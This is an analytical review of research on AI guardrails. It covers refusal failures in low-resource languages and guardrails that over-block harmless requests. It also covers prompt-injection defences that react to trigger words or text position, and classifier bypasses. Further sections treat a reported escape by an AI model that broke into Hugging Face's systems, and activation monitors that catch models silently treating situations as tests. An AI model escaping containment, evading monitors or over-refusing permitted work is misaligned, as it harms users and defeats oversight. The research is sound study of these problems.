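Translating a request changes its words but is meant to keep its meaning, so it is a useful test of whether a model recognises harm. Models often refuse less in low-resource languages, which have little training text. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that removing the English refusal direction also stops refusals in other languages. It attributed many missed refusals to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, so these would be failures to recognise harm.

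Aziz and colleagues disagree. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. A harm direction computed from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85. However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along that direction. For example, a model might refuse requests that score above 5. If a harmful request scores 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, and harmless requests score about 1 in both, the Swahili request is still easy to tell apart from the harmless ones, but the model won't refuse it.

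To correct this, Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. They added the harm direction when the classifier flagged a prompt and removed it otherwise. Refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. The causes of the remaining misses varied by model. The classifier had failed to flag 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, but it had flagged 68% of those that Qwen still answered.

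Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, replied that the harmless prompts in that study were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless prompts and then with the harmful-looking ones in XSTest. The table shows the AUROC for some of these languages:

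| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, unrelated | Qwen2.5 7B, similar | Aya Expanse 8B, unrelated | Aya Expanse 8B, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

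On similar prompts, the probe trained only on English performs close to chance in Amharic. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations scored about equally well on an automatic quality check. The model could still recognise harm in Amharic but represent it along another direction, which the English probe would miss.

*Minionese* avoids this problem by training separate probes for each language. It covers 18 languages and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. It pairs each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar structure and length. On translated prompts, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the best-resourced languages, but 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba.

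The probes detected harm with an AUROC of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource group of languages. They could detect it in Swahili, even though Qwen and Aya failed to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests in that language. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probes performed close to chance in late layers. When the researchers classified the failures, most were "mixed", with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weak. A few in the lowest-resource languages were failures of recognition, and none were purely failures of refusal.

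One of their results complicates this account. If weak recognition causes weak refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. Across languages, the two signals were positively correlated in Qwen (0.53) but negatively correlated in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68).

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 14B in three more languages. The table reports separation as a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when harmful and harmless prompts form more distinct groups.

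| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Not refused after adding the English refusal direction | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

The low separation in Tajik and Bashkir suggests a failure of recognition. Adding the English direction restored many refusals, so the model can still refuse in these languages if the signal is strong enough. This doesn't show that it had recognised the harm, because adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests. Ivanova found that the Bashkir refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for the tests but more similar to it in later layers. Measuring at one layer could therefore understate what the model represents.

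These studies' results are harder to interpret because all four measured activations mainly at or near the end of the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, activations there reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Harmful and harmless requests might look alike at that point only because the model is about to answer both. Repeating the tests at the last token of the request would help, if the requests end in similar ways.

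*Minionese* and Ivanova also count every response that isn't a refusal as compliance. A model that misunderstood a request in Bashkir and wrote something harmless would therefore count as having complied. Misunderstanding a request is different from understanding it and not recognising the harm.

### What "recognise" can mean

Zhao and colleagues measure a model's "belief" that a request is harmful by whether the model's activation is closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. This is a reasonable measurement, but "belief" suggests that the model uses the information, and an activation could be close to the harmful average because of the request's topic.

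Their question about harm supports a stronger sense of "recognise". If changing a direction changes the model's answer to whether a request could cause harm, its judgement depends on something along that direction. We can then fairly say that the model recognises harm, at least in a limited sense. However, that result comes from plain requests. For requests the model fails to refuse, the evidence is mostly that harm can still be read from its activations.

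Reblitz-Richardson ran the closest test of both together, using artificially caused misses. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed its score for moral judgements (0.73 versus 0.75). So a model can lose its refusals and keep a related kind of judgement. A test on natural misses would take harmful requests that a model had answered and ask the model, in the same language, whether each one could cause harm. If it said yes, and removing the harm direction changed its answer, that would be good evidence that it had recognised the harm and failed to refuse.

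## Why do guardrails block harmless requests?

A guardrail can block a harmless request for at least four reasons. The company may have set a cautious threshold, so the guardrail also blocks requests that are only slightly suspicious. The guardrail may have learned to react to a surface cue, such as a word that often appeared in harmful training examples. The company may have deliberately prohibited that type of request because the same work could help an attacker. Or the guardrail may lack context about the user, for example that the person asking about a virus works in a vaccine laboratory.

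Each cause needs a different remedy. A company can raise a threshold in minutes, but the guardrail will still rely on surface cues. Retraining won't help if the guardrail already applies the policy correctly.

### Telling the causes apart

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's security analyst copies a suspicious command from a server log and asks what it did. The guardrail scores the request 0.62 and blocks it because the threshold is 0.5.

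| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious threshold | Compare the score with those of known harmless and harmful requests | Many harmless requests score about 0.62, but few harmful ones score that low |
| Surface cue | Reword the request without changing its meaning | The score falls sharply when the cue goes, but not after other rewordings |
| Policy | Ask several reviewers to apply the written rules | They agree that the rules cover the request |
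| Missing context | Tell the reviewers who is asking and why | They change their minds about whether to allow it |

A block can have more than one cause. If a single alarming word raised the score from 0.2 to 0.62, a threshold of 0.7 would have let the request through, but the word would still cause errors on other requests. A policy may also cover log analysis only because the company can't check who its users are.

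Only the company can run most of these tests. A user can reword the request and see whether the block disappears. If it does, that is only weak evidence that a surface cue caused the block, because any small change might move a borderline request below the threshold.

### Surface cues in defences against prompt attacks

Guard models such as WildGuard learn to rely on keywords from unbalanced training data, and defences against prompt attacks seem to have a similar problem. In a prompt attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. StruQ and SecAlign train chat models to ignore such instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using only harmless inputs (*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, 2026).

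They first put two unrelated exam questions in each prompt. The table shows how often the models failed to answer each question on MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects:

| Model and defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The figure for the second question was 4% or less for the undefended models. Li, Yu and colleagues explain that attack examples in the training data tend to have the malicious instruction late in the prompt, so models trained on them learned to treat later text as suspicious.

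The comparison between the two positions is fair because the researchers paired the questions at random. The comparison with the undefended models is less clear because, according to the paper, those models were asked one question at a time. A follow-up test with five questions per prompt is a better control. In that test, undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the version trained with StruQ answered far less often from the second question onwards.

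These failures may not all be refusals. Li, Yu and colleagues counted a refusal whenever they couldn't extract an answer, which would include a model that stopped after answering the first question. For Llama, they also put the second question in a separate input field. StruQ trains models to prioritize the instruction field over data fields, and SecAlign builds on the same idea, so ignoring a question in the input field is arguably the intended behavior. Mistral received both questions in the same field, so its results are better evidence for a position cue.

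Li, Yu and colleagues next tested trigger words, which are common in attacks but can also appear in harmless text, such as "override". They used 113 harmless prompts that each contained three such words. The table shows how often five prompt guards, which are separate classifiers that look for attacks, flagged them:

| Prompt guard | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without the trigger words |
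|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 50% in false refusals from a single trigger word, matches Lakera Guard's increase from 9.1% to 58.5%. But the first two columns come from different prompts, and the prompts in the second had three trigger words each. The last column is a better control because it changes only the trigger words. Removing them lowered Lakera Guard's rate by just 11 points, so something else in those prompts must have caused most of its false positives. For ProtectAI v2, the trigger words account for 30 points. Li, Yu and colleagues also report that inserting a random technical term instead didn't raise refusals, but their results tables don't include this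 control.

The effect was much smaller in the chat models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. On the prompts with trigger words, their false-positive rates ranged from 3 percentage points below to 12 above those of the undefended models. The models only had to judge whether each prompt was an attack, so the test didn't measure whether they would have refused to answer it.

The evidence on unfamiliar topics is weaker still. Llama's average accuracy on three exam benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% after training with StruQ, and Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 10.1% after training with SecAlign. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to topics missing from the defences' training data. However, lower accuracy doesn't show that the models refused more often. The researchers also didn't compare these topics with familiar ones, so the training may have made the models worse at everything.

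### One opening word

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of a surface cue. It examines versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, trained on VLGuard, a dataset that pairs unsafe requests with refusals. Over 80% of the safe requests in VLGuard begin with "what", and only unsafe requests begin with "share".

Chen, Yao and colleagues reworded harmless requests so that they began with "Share". One safety-trained version of the model rejected 4.5% of the original requests and 91.8% of the reworded ones. Before safety training, the model rejected 0.4% of each set, so the rewording didn't make the requests objectionable in themselves. When the researchers replaced "Share" with a blank placeholder, the probability of a rejection fell. These tests are strong evidence that the word caused the rejections.

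The over-caution had other causes too. The same trained version rejected 68.7% of harmless requests from a second dataset, SPA-VL, before any rewording, compared with 14.7% for the original model.

As a remedy, Chen, Yao and colleagues tried machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose harmful knowledge instead of teaching it to refuse. With the better of two methods, the model rejected only 7.6% of the harmless VLGuard requests that began with "Share". But it responded to most unsafe requests with irrelevant text, which doesn't count as a rejection, and it may also have done this with harmless requests. Its accuracy on four ordinary image-question benchmarks fell by less than two points, which suggests that most harmless requests still received useful answers.

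### The Claude Fable 5 classifiers

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with separate classifiers to screen requests. According to the launch announcement, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model sooner, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

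That figure includes sessions in which the classifiers were right, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The average also hides large differences between users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers rerouted all of them and no others, the average would be only 3%, but biologists would never get an answer from Fable 5 about their work.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate varied widely by benchmark, reaching 100% on ProgramBench. Anthropic has acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

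Some of these complaints may be about the policy rather than errors in applying it. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists building cutting-edge AI among the subjects the classifiers flagged. An AI researcher whose everyday work triggered a fallback might therefore have been working on something Anthropic meant the classifiers to flag.

Later that month, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier to stop a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic then published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

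| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, developing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
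| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

This list makes it easier to explain a particular block. The policy blocks a penetration tester who has a client's permission, because Anthropic can't yet check who has permission and so treats everyone alike. The safety margin probably blocks someone scanning public systems. If a programmer's debugging request triggers the classifier, Anthropic would call that a likely false positive, but we can't tell from the list whether a low threshold or a surface cue caused it.

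Anthropic changed both the rules and the training in the August update to the biology classifier, so the 85% fall in biology fallbacks could come from a narrower policy, better recognition of harmless requests, or both. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no miss rate.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked after the update. Anthropic says this is because beneficial and harmful work in these fields can look the same. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Even a better classifier can't distinguish beneficial requests from harmful ones if they are worded identically.

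### Blocked incident analysis at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, quoted in The Stack, said its staff tried to analyse the logs with models from commercial providers. This required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The staff then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure.

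Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, cited the case in August as an example of the "safety penalty", its term for what defenders lose when guardrails interfere with legitimate security work. Talos says the switch delayed Hugging Face's response and that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly.

Claude Opus and Fable blocked the requests, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, so its policy probably doesn't explain the blocks. If Opus also refused, Fable's unusually large safety margin can't be the whole explanation either.

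A surface cue may have triggered the guardrail, because the logs contained the same commands an attacker would type. Missing context may also explain the block, since an attacker could paste in the same commands and claim to be investigating them. Anthropic could test for a surface cue by replacing the commands with plain descriptions of what they do and comparing the scores. It could test for missing context by asking reviewers whether they would allow the request from an unknown user and from a confirmed member of Hugging Face's security team.

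Access programmes for trusted users are more general evidence that missing context matters, because the right response to a request in these programmes depends on who sent it. Anthropic gives selected cyberdefenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some life-science researchers, and lets vetted institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects.

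Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse requests, but gives no refusal rate of its own. User reports aren't enough to calculate one, because people complain about blocks that interrupt their work but have no reason to report requests that went through. Teams that measure refusals should also record which rule each blocked request allegedly broke and whether rewording it helped, because the refusal rate alone doesn't identify what needs fixing.

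### Does catching more harm mean more over-blocking?

When Joad and colleagues steered chat models towards refusal, the models refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biology questions, suggests that this trade-off isn't inevitable. It tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by experts. A model should refuse 398 of these and answer the other 144, which include harmless questions about risky subjects.

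Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts in May and 73.5% on 2 July, while its score on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. Almost all the July refusals came from the interface around the model, and none of the May refusals did, so Google appears to have added or switched on a separate filter between the two runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result for Beam, which refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts and answered only slightly fewer harmless ones than the models it was compared with.

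The most cautious models do show a trade-off between refusing dangerous prompts and answering harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the highest share of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts. Most of the harmless questions Sonnet refused were close to the boundary between safe and dangerous subjects. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by SecureBio, which created the benchmark, calls the trade-off "real but bounded".

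A hypothetical example shows how these results can be consistent. Suppose harmless requests score from 0 to 5 and harmful ones from 4 to 9. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 catches many more harmful requests and blocks no harmless ones. Lowering it further to 4 catches the remaining harmful requests but also blocks some harmless ones.

The change to Gemini may have been of the first kind, while the most cautious Claude models may be in the range where the scores overlap. Joad and colleagues deliberately chose test prompts in that range, with each model already refusing half of each group. Steering also pushes every request in the same direction, much like lowering a threshold. A new filter can do better if it separates the two groups more clearly, for instance by giving harmless requests scores from 0 to 3. Gemini's results don't show whether its filter does this, because the model already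 answered nearly all the harmless prompts. Harmless questions that are difficult for Gemini would be a better test.

BioTIER also can't detect over-blocking that comes from policy or missing context. Its prompts that models should refuse include 149 about dual-use research, which Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to ask about. Responses are scored as if the user were a member of the public, so refusing a virologist counts as correct.

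Small losses on the harmless prompts also matter more than they appear to. A one-point drop is only one or two of the 144 prompts, but harmful requests are rare in live traffic, so the same drop there could produce more false positives than correct blocks.

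## When do interpretability findings about guardrails mislead?

Much of the causal evidence about guardrails comes from changing one part of a model at a time. Furniturewala and Zubiaga, for example, switched off 144 attention heads one by one to find those that made toxicity classifiers fail. A list made this way can omit heads that matter a great deal, so it might be an incomplete starting point for an engineer trying to stop a guardrail from blocking harmless requests.

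### Two heads that can replace each other

Suppose a guard model gives a harmful request an unsafe score of 0.9. Two heads in the same layer, A and B, both detect the harm, and either one is enough to keep the score high. A researcher patches in the outputs that these heads produce on a harmless request. All the numbers are invented:

| Head A | Head B | Unsafe score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.9 |
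| Patched | Original | 0.9 |
| Original | Patched | 0.9 |
| Patched | Patched | 0.1 |

When either of two attention heads is enough to make a model refuse, patching one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one head at a time would probably conclude that neither matters. Deleting words from a request to find which ones trigger a block has the same weakness when either of two phrases is enough to trigger it.

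Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measure this kind of dependence with a contrast between four scores:

T = Y(both patched) − Y(only A patched) − Y(only B patched) + Y(neither patched)

If the two effects are additive, T is zero. In the example, T is 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9 = −0.8. When A is in an earlier layer and feeds into B, patching A also changes B's output. To get the second score, the researcher then has to hold B at its original output, which ordinary single-site patching doesn't do.

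Kadu and colleagues examined pairs of connected attention layers in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. From the connection between two layers, they predicted the form of an interaction that single-site patching would tend to miss. They then calculated how much this interaction would change the results of patching one layer at a time and of patching both together. In 171 runs, the change (in mean squared difference) was over ten times larger for joint patching. In 180 runs, this advantage was larger than for 95% of randomly chosen interactions.

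In these runs, single-site patching could in principle distinguish all the candidate mechanisms the researchers considered, but it gave only weak evidence about this interaction. The result also comes from reanalyzing data they had already inspected, and it shows how visible an interaction would be but does not show whether the models have one.

To test for a real interaction, Kadu and colleagues ran the four-score test on a well-studied group of heads in GPT-2 small. These heads help the model finish a sentence with the right name, such as "Mary" when the sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to". In the median run, changing an earlier head altered the effect of a later head's output by only 2.6% of its usual size, although the largest change within a run was typically about 17%. The changes were also small in a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts.

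So measurements of single heads can be nearly right, but the researchers couldn't have learned this from those measurements alone. When they used a model fitted to the single-site data to predict T, its typical error was 7.45 logits (the units of an AI model's raw scores), compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

Refusal may be harder to study than choosing a name, since Prakash and colleagues found signs that removing some refusal features switches on others. Testing every pair of parts is rarely practical, because a model with 1,000 attention heads has almost 500,000 pairs of them. The gates that Feng and colleagues trained on guard models partly avoid this problem by switching off many parts at once.

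### Estimating patching with gradients

Even single-site patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a model with a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead. If a is a component's activation, a + δ is the activation to patch in, and M is the score the researcher cares about, then

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

attribution patching = ∇M(a) · δ

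Attribution patching is a first-order approximation that assumes the score keeps changing at the rate given by the gradient ∇M(a) all the way from a to a + δ. It works well only when the score is close to linear along that path.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose adding a second-order term:

corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Suppose the activation is a single number, δ is 2, the gradient is 0.1 and the second derivative is 0.3. Attribution patching gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The correction adds ½ × 0.3 × 2² = 0.6, for a total of 0.8. If the true effect is 0.9, the uncorrected estimate misses most of it.

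A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a warning. In the example, the ratio of correction to estimate is 3, so the estimate shouldn't be trusted. In a small model, Zhang and Wang flagged every component with a ratio above 0.3 and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the warning is better for choosing what to recheck than for rejecting results.

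One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. Its ratio was 1.32, well above the warning level, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

The next table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. The method in the last column splits the path from a to a + δ into five steps and corrects each one.

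| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia 410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction clearly helps on some tasks, but it hardly changes the large errors on factual recall. For Pythia, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. According to the paper's text, a single correction reduces errors on attention heads by 72% to 90%, but only one of the 14 cases in its main comparison shows a reduction that large.

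Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to the change, so examining the patched component alone won't reveal it. None of their tasks involves refusals or guard models. They mostly changed a single token or name, but harmful and harmless requests often differ by more. Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the result of patching one component at a time, so heads A and B would still appear not to matter.

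### Repairs that also block harmless neighbours

Researchers often support an explanation of a failure by using it to fix the failure. The fix is weaker evidence if it works by making the model refuse anything similar.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested this on attempts to repair missed refusals. They collected 400 cases in which a model had given usable help with a harmful request, 50 from each of eight open chat models. They then evaluated four repair methods on four of the models. These methods are forms of steering, meant to correct behaviour rather than to find its cause, although the paper calls them "activation patching".

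For each failure, a language model wrote 19 variants of the harmful request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless prompts, five with the structure of the original and five with its alarming words. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts (the original and its variants) that were refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts that were answered.

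| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

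All four methods generalised to many of the close variants. Some of that success would have occurred without any repair, because the original models already refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts. Rewording a request was sometimes enough to restore the refusal.

AST adds a refusal direction to every prompt, while AdaSteer adjusts the strength of steering according to a signal of harm. Gemma refused almost the same share of harmful prompts under both methods, but it answered only 28.4% of harmless prompts under AST, compared with 86.7% under AdaSteer. A test with only harmful prompts would have made the two methods look equally good.

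A general benchmark can also fail to show this damage. CAST, which steers only when a prompt's activations match a chosen pattern, lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU exam questions by just 0.07 percentage points, but the share of harmless neighbours Llama answered fell by 26.3 points. The benchmark drop can also be the larger one. AlphaSteer lowered Gemma's MMLU accuracy by 10.2 points and the share of harmless neighbours Gemma answered by only 4 points.

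The two kinds of harmless prompt help identify what a repair reacts to. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused harmless prompts that shared the structure of the original request. With CAST, Gemma lost more answers to prompts that shared the original request's vocabulary. An engineer would need different training examples to fix these two problems.

### A stricter search for safety neurons

A search through a million neurons will, by chance, turn up some that only appear to control refusal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to exclude these in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They studied ten vision-language models, which accept both text and images, and asked whether the same neurons cause the models to refuse both harmful text and harmful images.

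| Step | What the researchers did | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe screen | Compared activations on harmful requests the model refused and safe ones it answered, and kept about 2,000 neurons | Testing every neuron would take too long |
| Mean-activation patching | Replaced each neuron's activation with its average on safe requests | The neuron may only correlate with refusal, and setting it to zero could disrupt the model in other ways |
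| Control neurons | Did the same to 300 neurons from outside the candidate group | Changing almost any neuron can shift the output slightly |
| Correction for multiple testing | Limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5% | About 100 of 2,000 irrelevant neurons would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance |
| Three rounds | Silenced the confirmed neurons and searched again | Backup neurons may become active only when others are silent |

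For each candidate, they measured how much patching lowered the probability that the model would begin with a refusal, then compared this with the controls:

Z = (average drop for the neuron − average drop for controls) ÷ standard deviation for controls

If patching a neuron lowers the probability by 0.011 on average, and the controls average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.002, Z is 5. A Z that high would be very unlikely for a neuron that behaves like the controls.

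The repeated search found many neurons that the first round missed. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final total.

Li and colleagues found 48 to 130 neurons per model for harmful text, but only 0 to 9 for harmful images. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusals of directly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, while silencing the image neurons changed them by about one point. Silencing the text neurons also lowered refusals by about 20 points on average when a harmful image came with a neutral question.

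Testing on new data prevented at least one misleading conclusion. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silencing a single image neuron lowered refusals by 40 points on held-out images from the same collections used to find the neuron, but had no effect on a separate benchmark. Although the neuron had passed every statistical check, it was probably tied to something specific to those collections.

The text neurons don't fully explain refusal either. Silencing them lowered Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate on directly harmful requests by only 8 points, from 98.3%. The search looked for neurons that affect the opening words of an answer, so it could find neurons that control stock phrases such as "I cannot" rather than the decision to refuse. In some models, silencing the neurons mainly removed those phrases, and the model still refused with different wording.

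Image safety may still have a mechanism, even though the search found few image neurons. GLM-4.1V refused only 5.7% of the harmful images used in the search, so there was little refusal behaviour to locate. Gemma 4 is more informative, because it refused over 90% and still had no confirmed image neurons. Li and colleagues conclude that its visual safety, like that of the other models, is spread across many neurons. Alternatively, two or more neurons may be able to fully replace each other, like heads A and B. Each would fail when tested alone, so the search would never silence one and reveal the effect of the others.

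The paper's estimate that text safety occupies about five directions needs similar caution. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five directions at the best layer lowered refusals by 5 points, compared with 1 point for random directions. Removing 100 directions lowered them by only 7 points. The effect levelled off early, but most refusals remained, so these directions can't contain the whole mechanism.

### Translating activations into text

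Finding every relevant component and working out how they interact has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from that goal towards safety work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

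One reason for the shift is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. A monitor that reads only a model's text may therefore miss more of what leads to an answer. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into readable text. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where Claude appeared to treat a situation as a test without saying so.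 The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

Those checks matter because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description might help rebuild an activation because it gets the general topic right, even if it gets the user's purpose wrong. For a guardrail, such a description could present a vaccine researcher's question as an attempt to make a weapon.

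If a monitor bases its verdict on a text description of a chat model's activation, the description explains the verdict but may still be wrong about what the chat model was computing. One way to test this would be to change the purpose stated in the description, rebuild the activation from the edited text and patch it into the chat model. If the model's answer didn't change as expected from the edited description, there would be less reason to trust the original.

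## Do guard models apply the policy they are given?

Some guard models take a written policy as part of their input, so a company can change what the models block by editing the policy. Developers usually check that this works by comparing the models' verdicts with labels from people or other models. But a match is weak evidence that a guard model followed the policy, because it could have reached the same verdict without using the policy.

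Suppose a workplace chatbot has the rule "Block insults aimed at a person, unless the user is quoting one to report it". A user writes, "Help me send this to Sam: you're an idiot." One guard model might block the request because it recognises an insult aimed at Sam, and another because it reacts to the word "idiot". A benchmark would score the two equally. They differ only when a user writes, "Help me report this from Sam: you're an idiot", which the rule allows but the second model would still block.

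A wrong label can also make a benchmark result misleading. If a user wants to tell Sam that his plan is idiotic, an annotator might label this a violation. A guard model that allows it because the insult is aimed at the plan and not at Sam has read the rule reasonably, but the benchmark counts this as a miss.

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) tried to measure both problems at Reddit, where they work. They used a language model to check whether the site's written rules supported over 193,000 decisions by a moderation model. In about 80% of the cases where human moderators judged that the moderation model had missed a violation, the rules could support its decision. About 6% of decisions matched the human label even though no rule supported them. More detailed rules lowered the share of ambiguous decisions by 10.8 percentage points.

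In a sample weighted towards disputed cases, the checking model found 87.3% of the moderation model's decisions defensible, 33 points above that model's F1 against human labels. F1 exaggerates the gap because it ignores posts that both the model and the moderators approved. They disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions, so they agreed on 66%, about 21 points below the share found defensible. The checking model may also have been lenient, because it was asked to look for a justification of a decision already made.

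### Labels and evidence in TRACE

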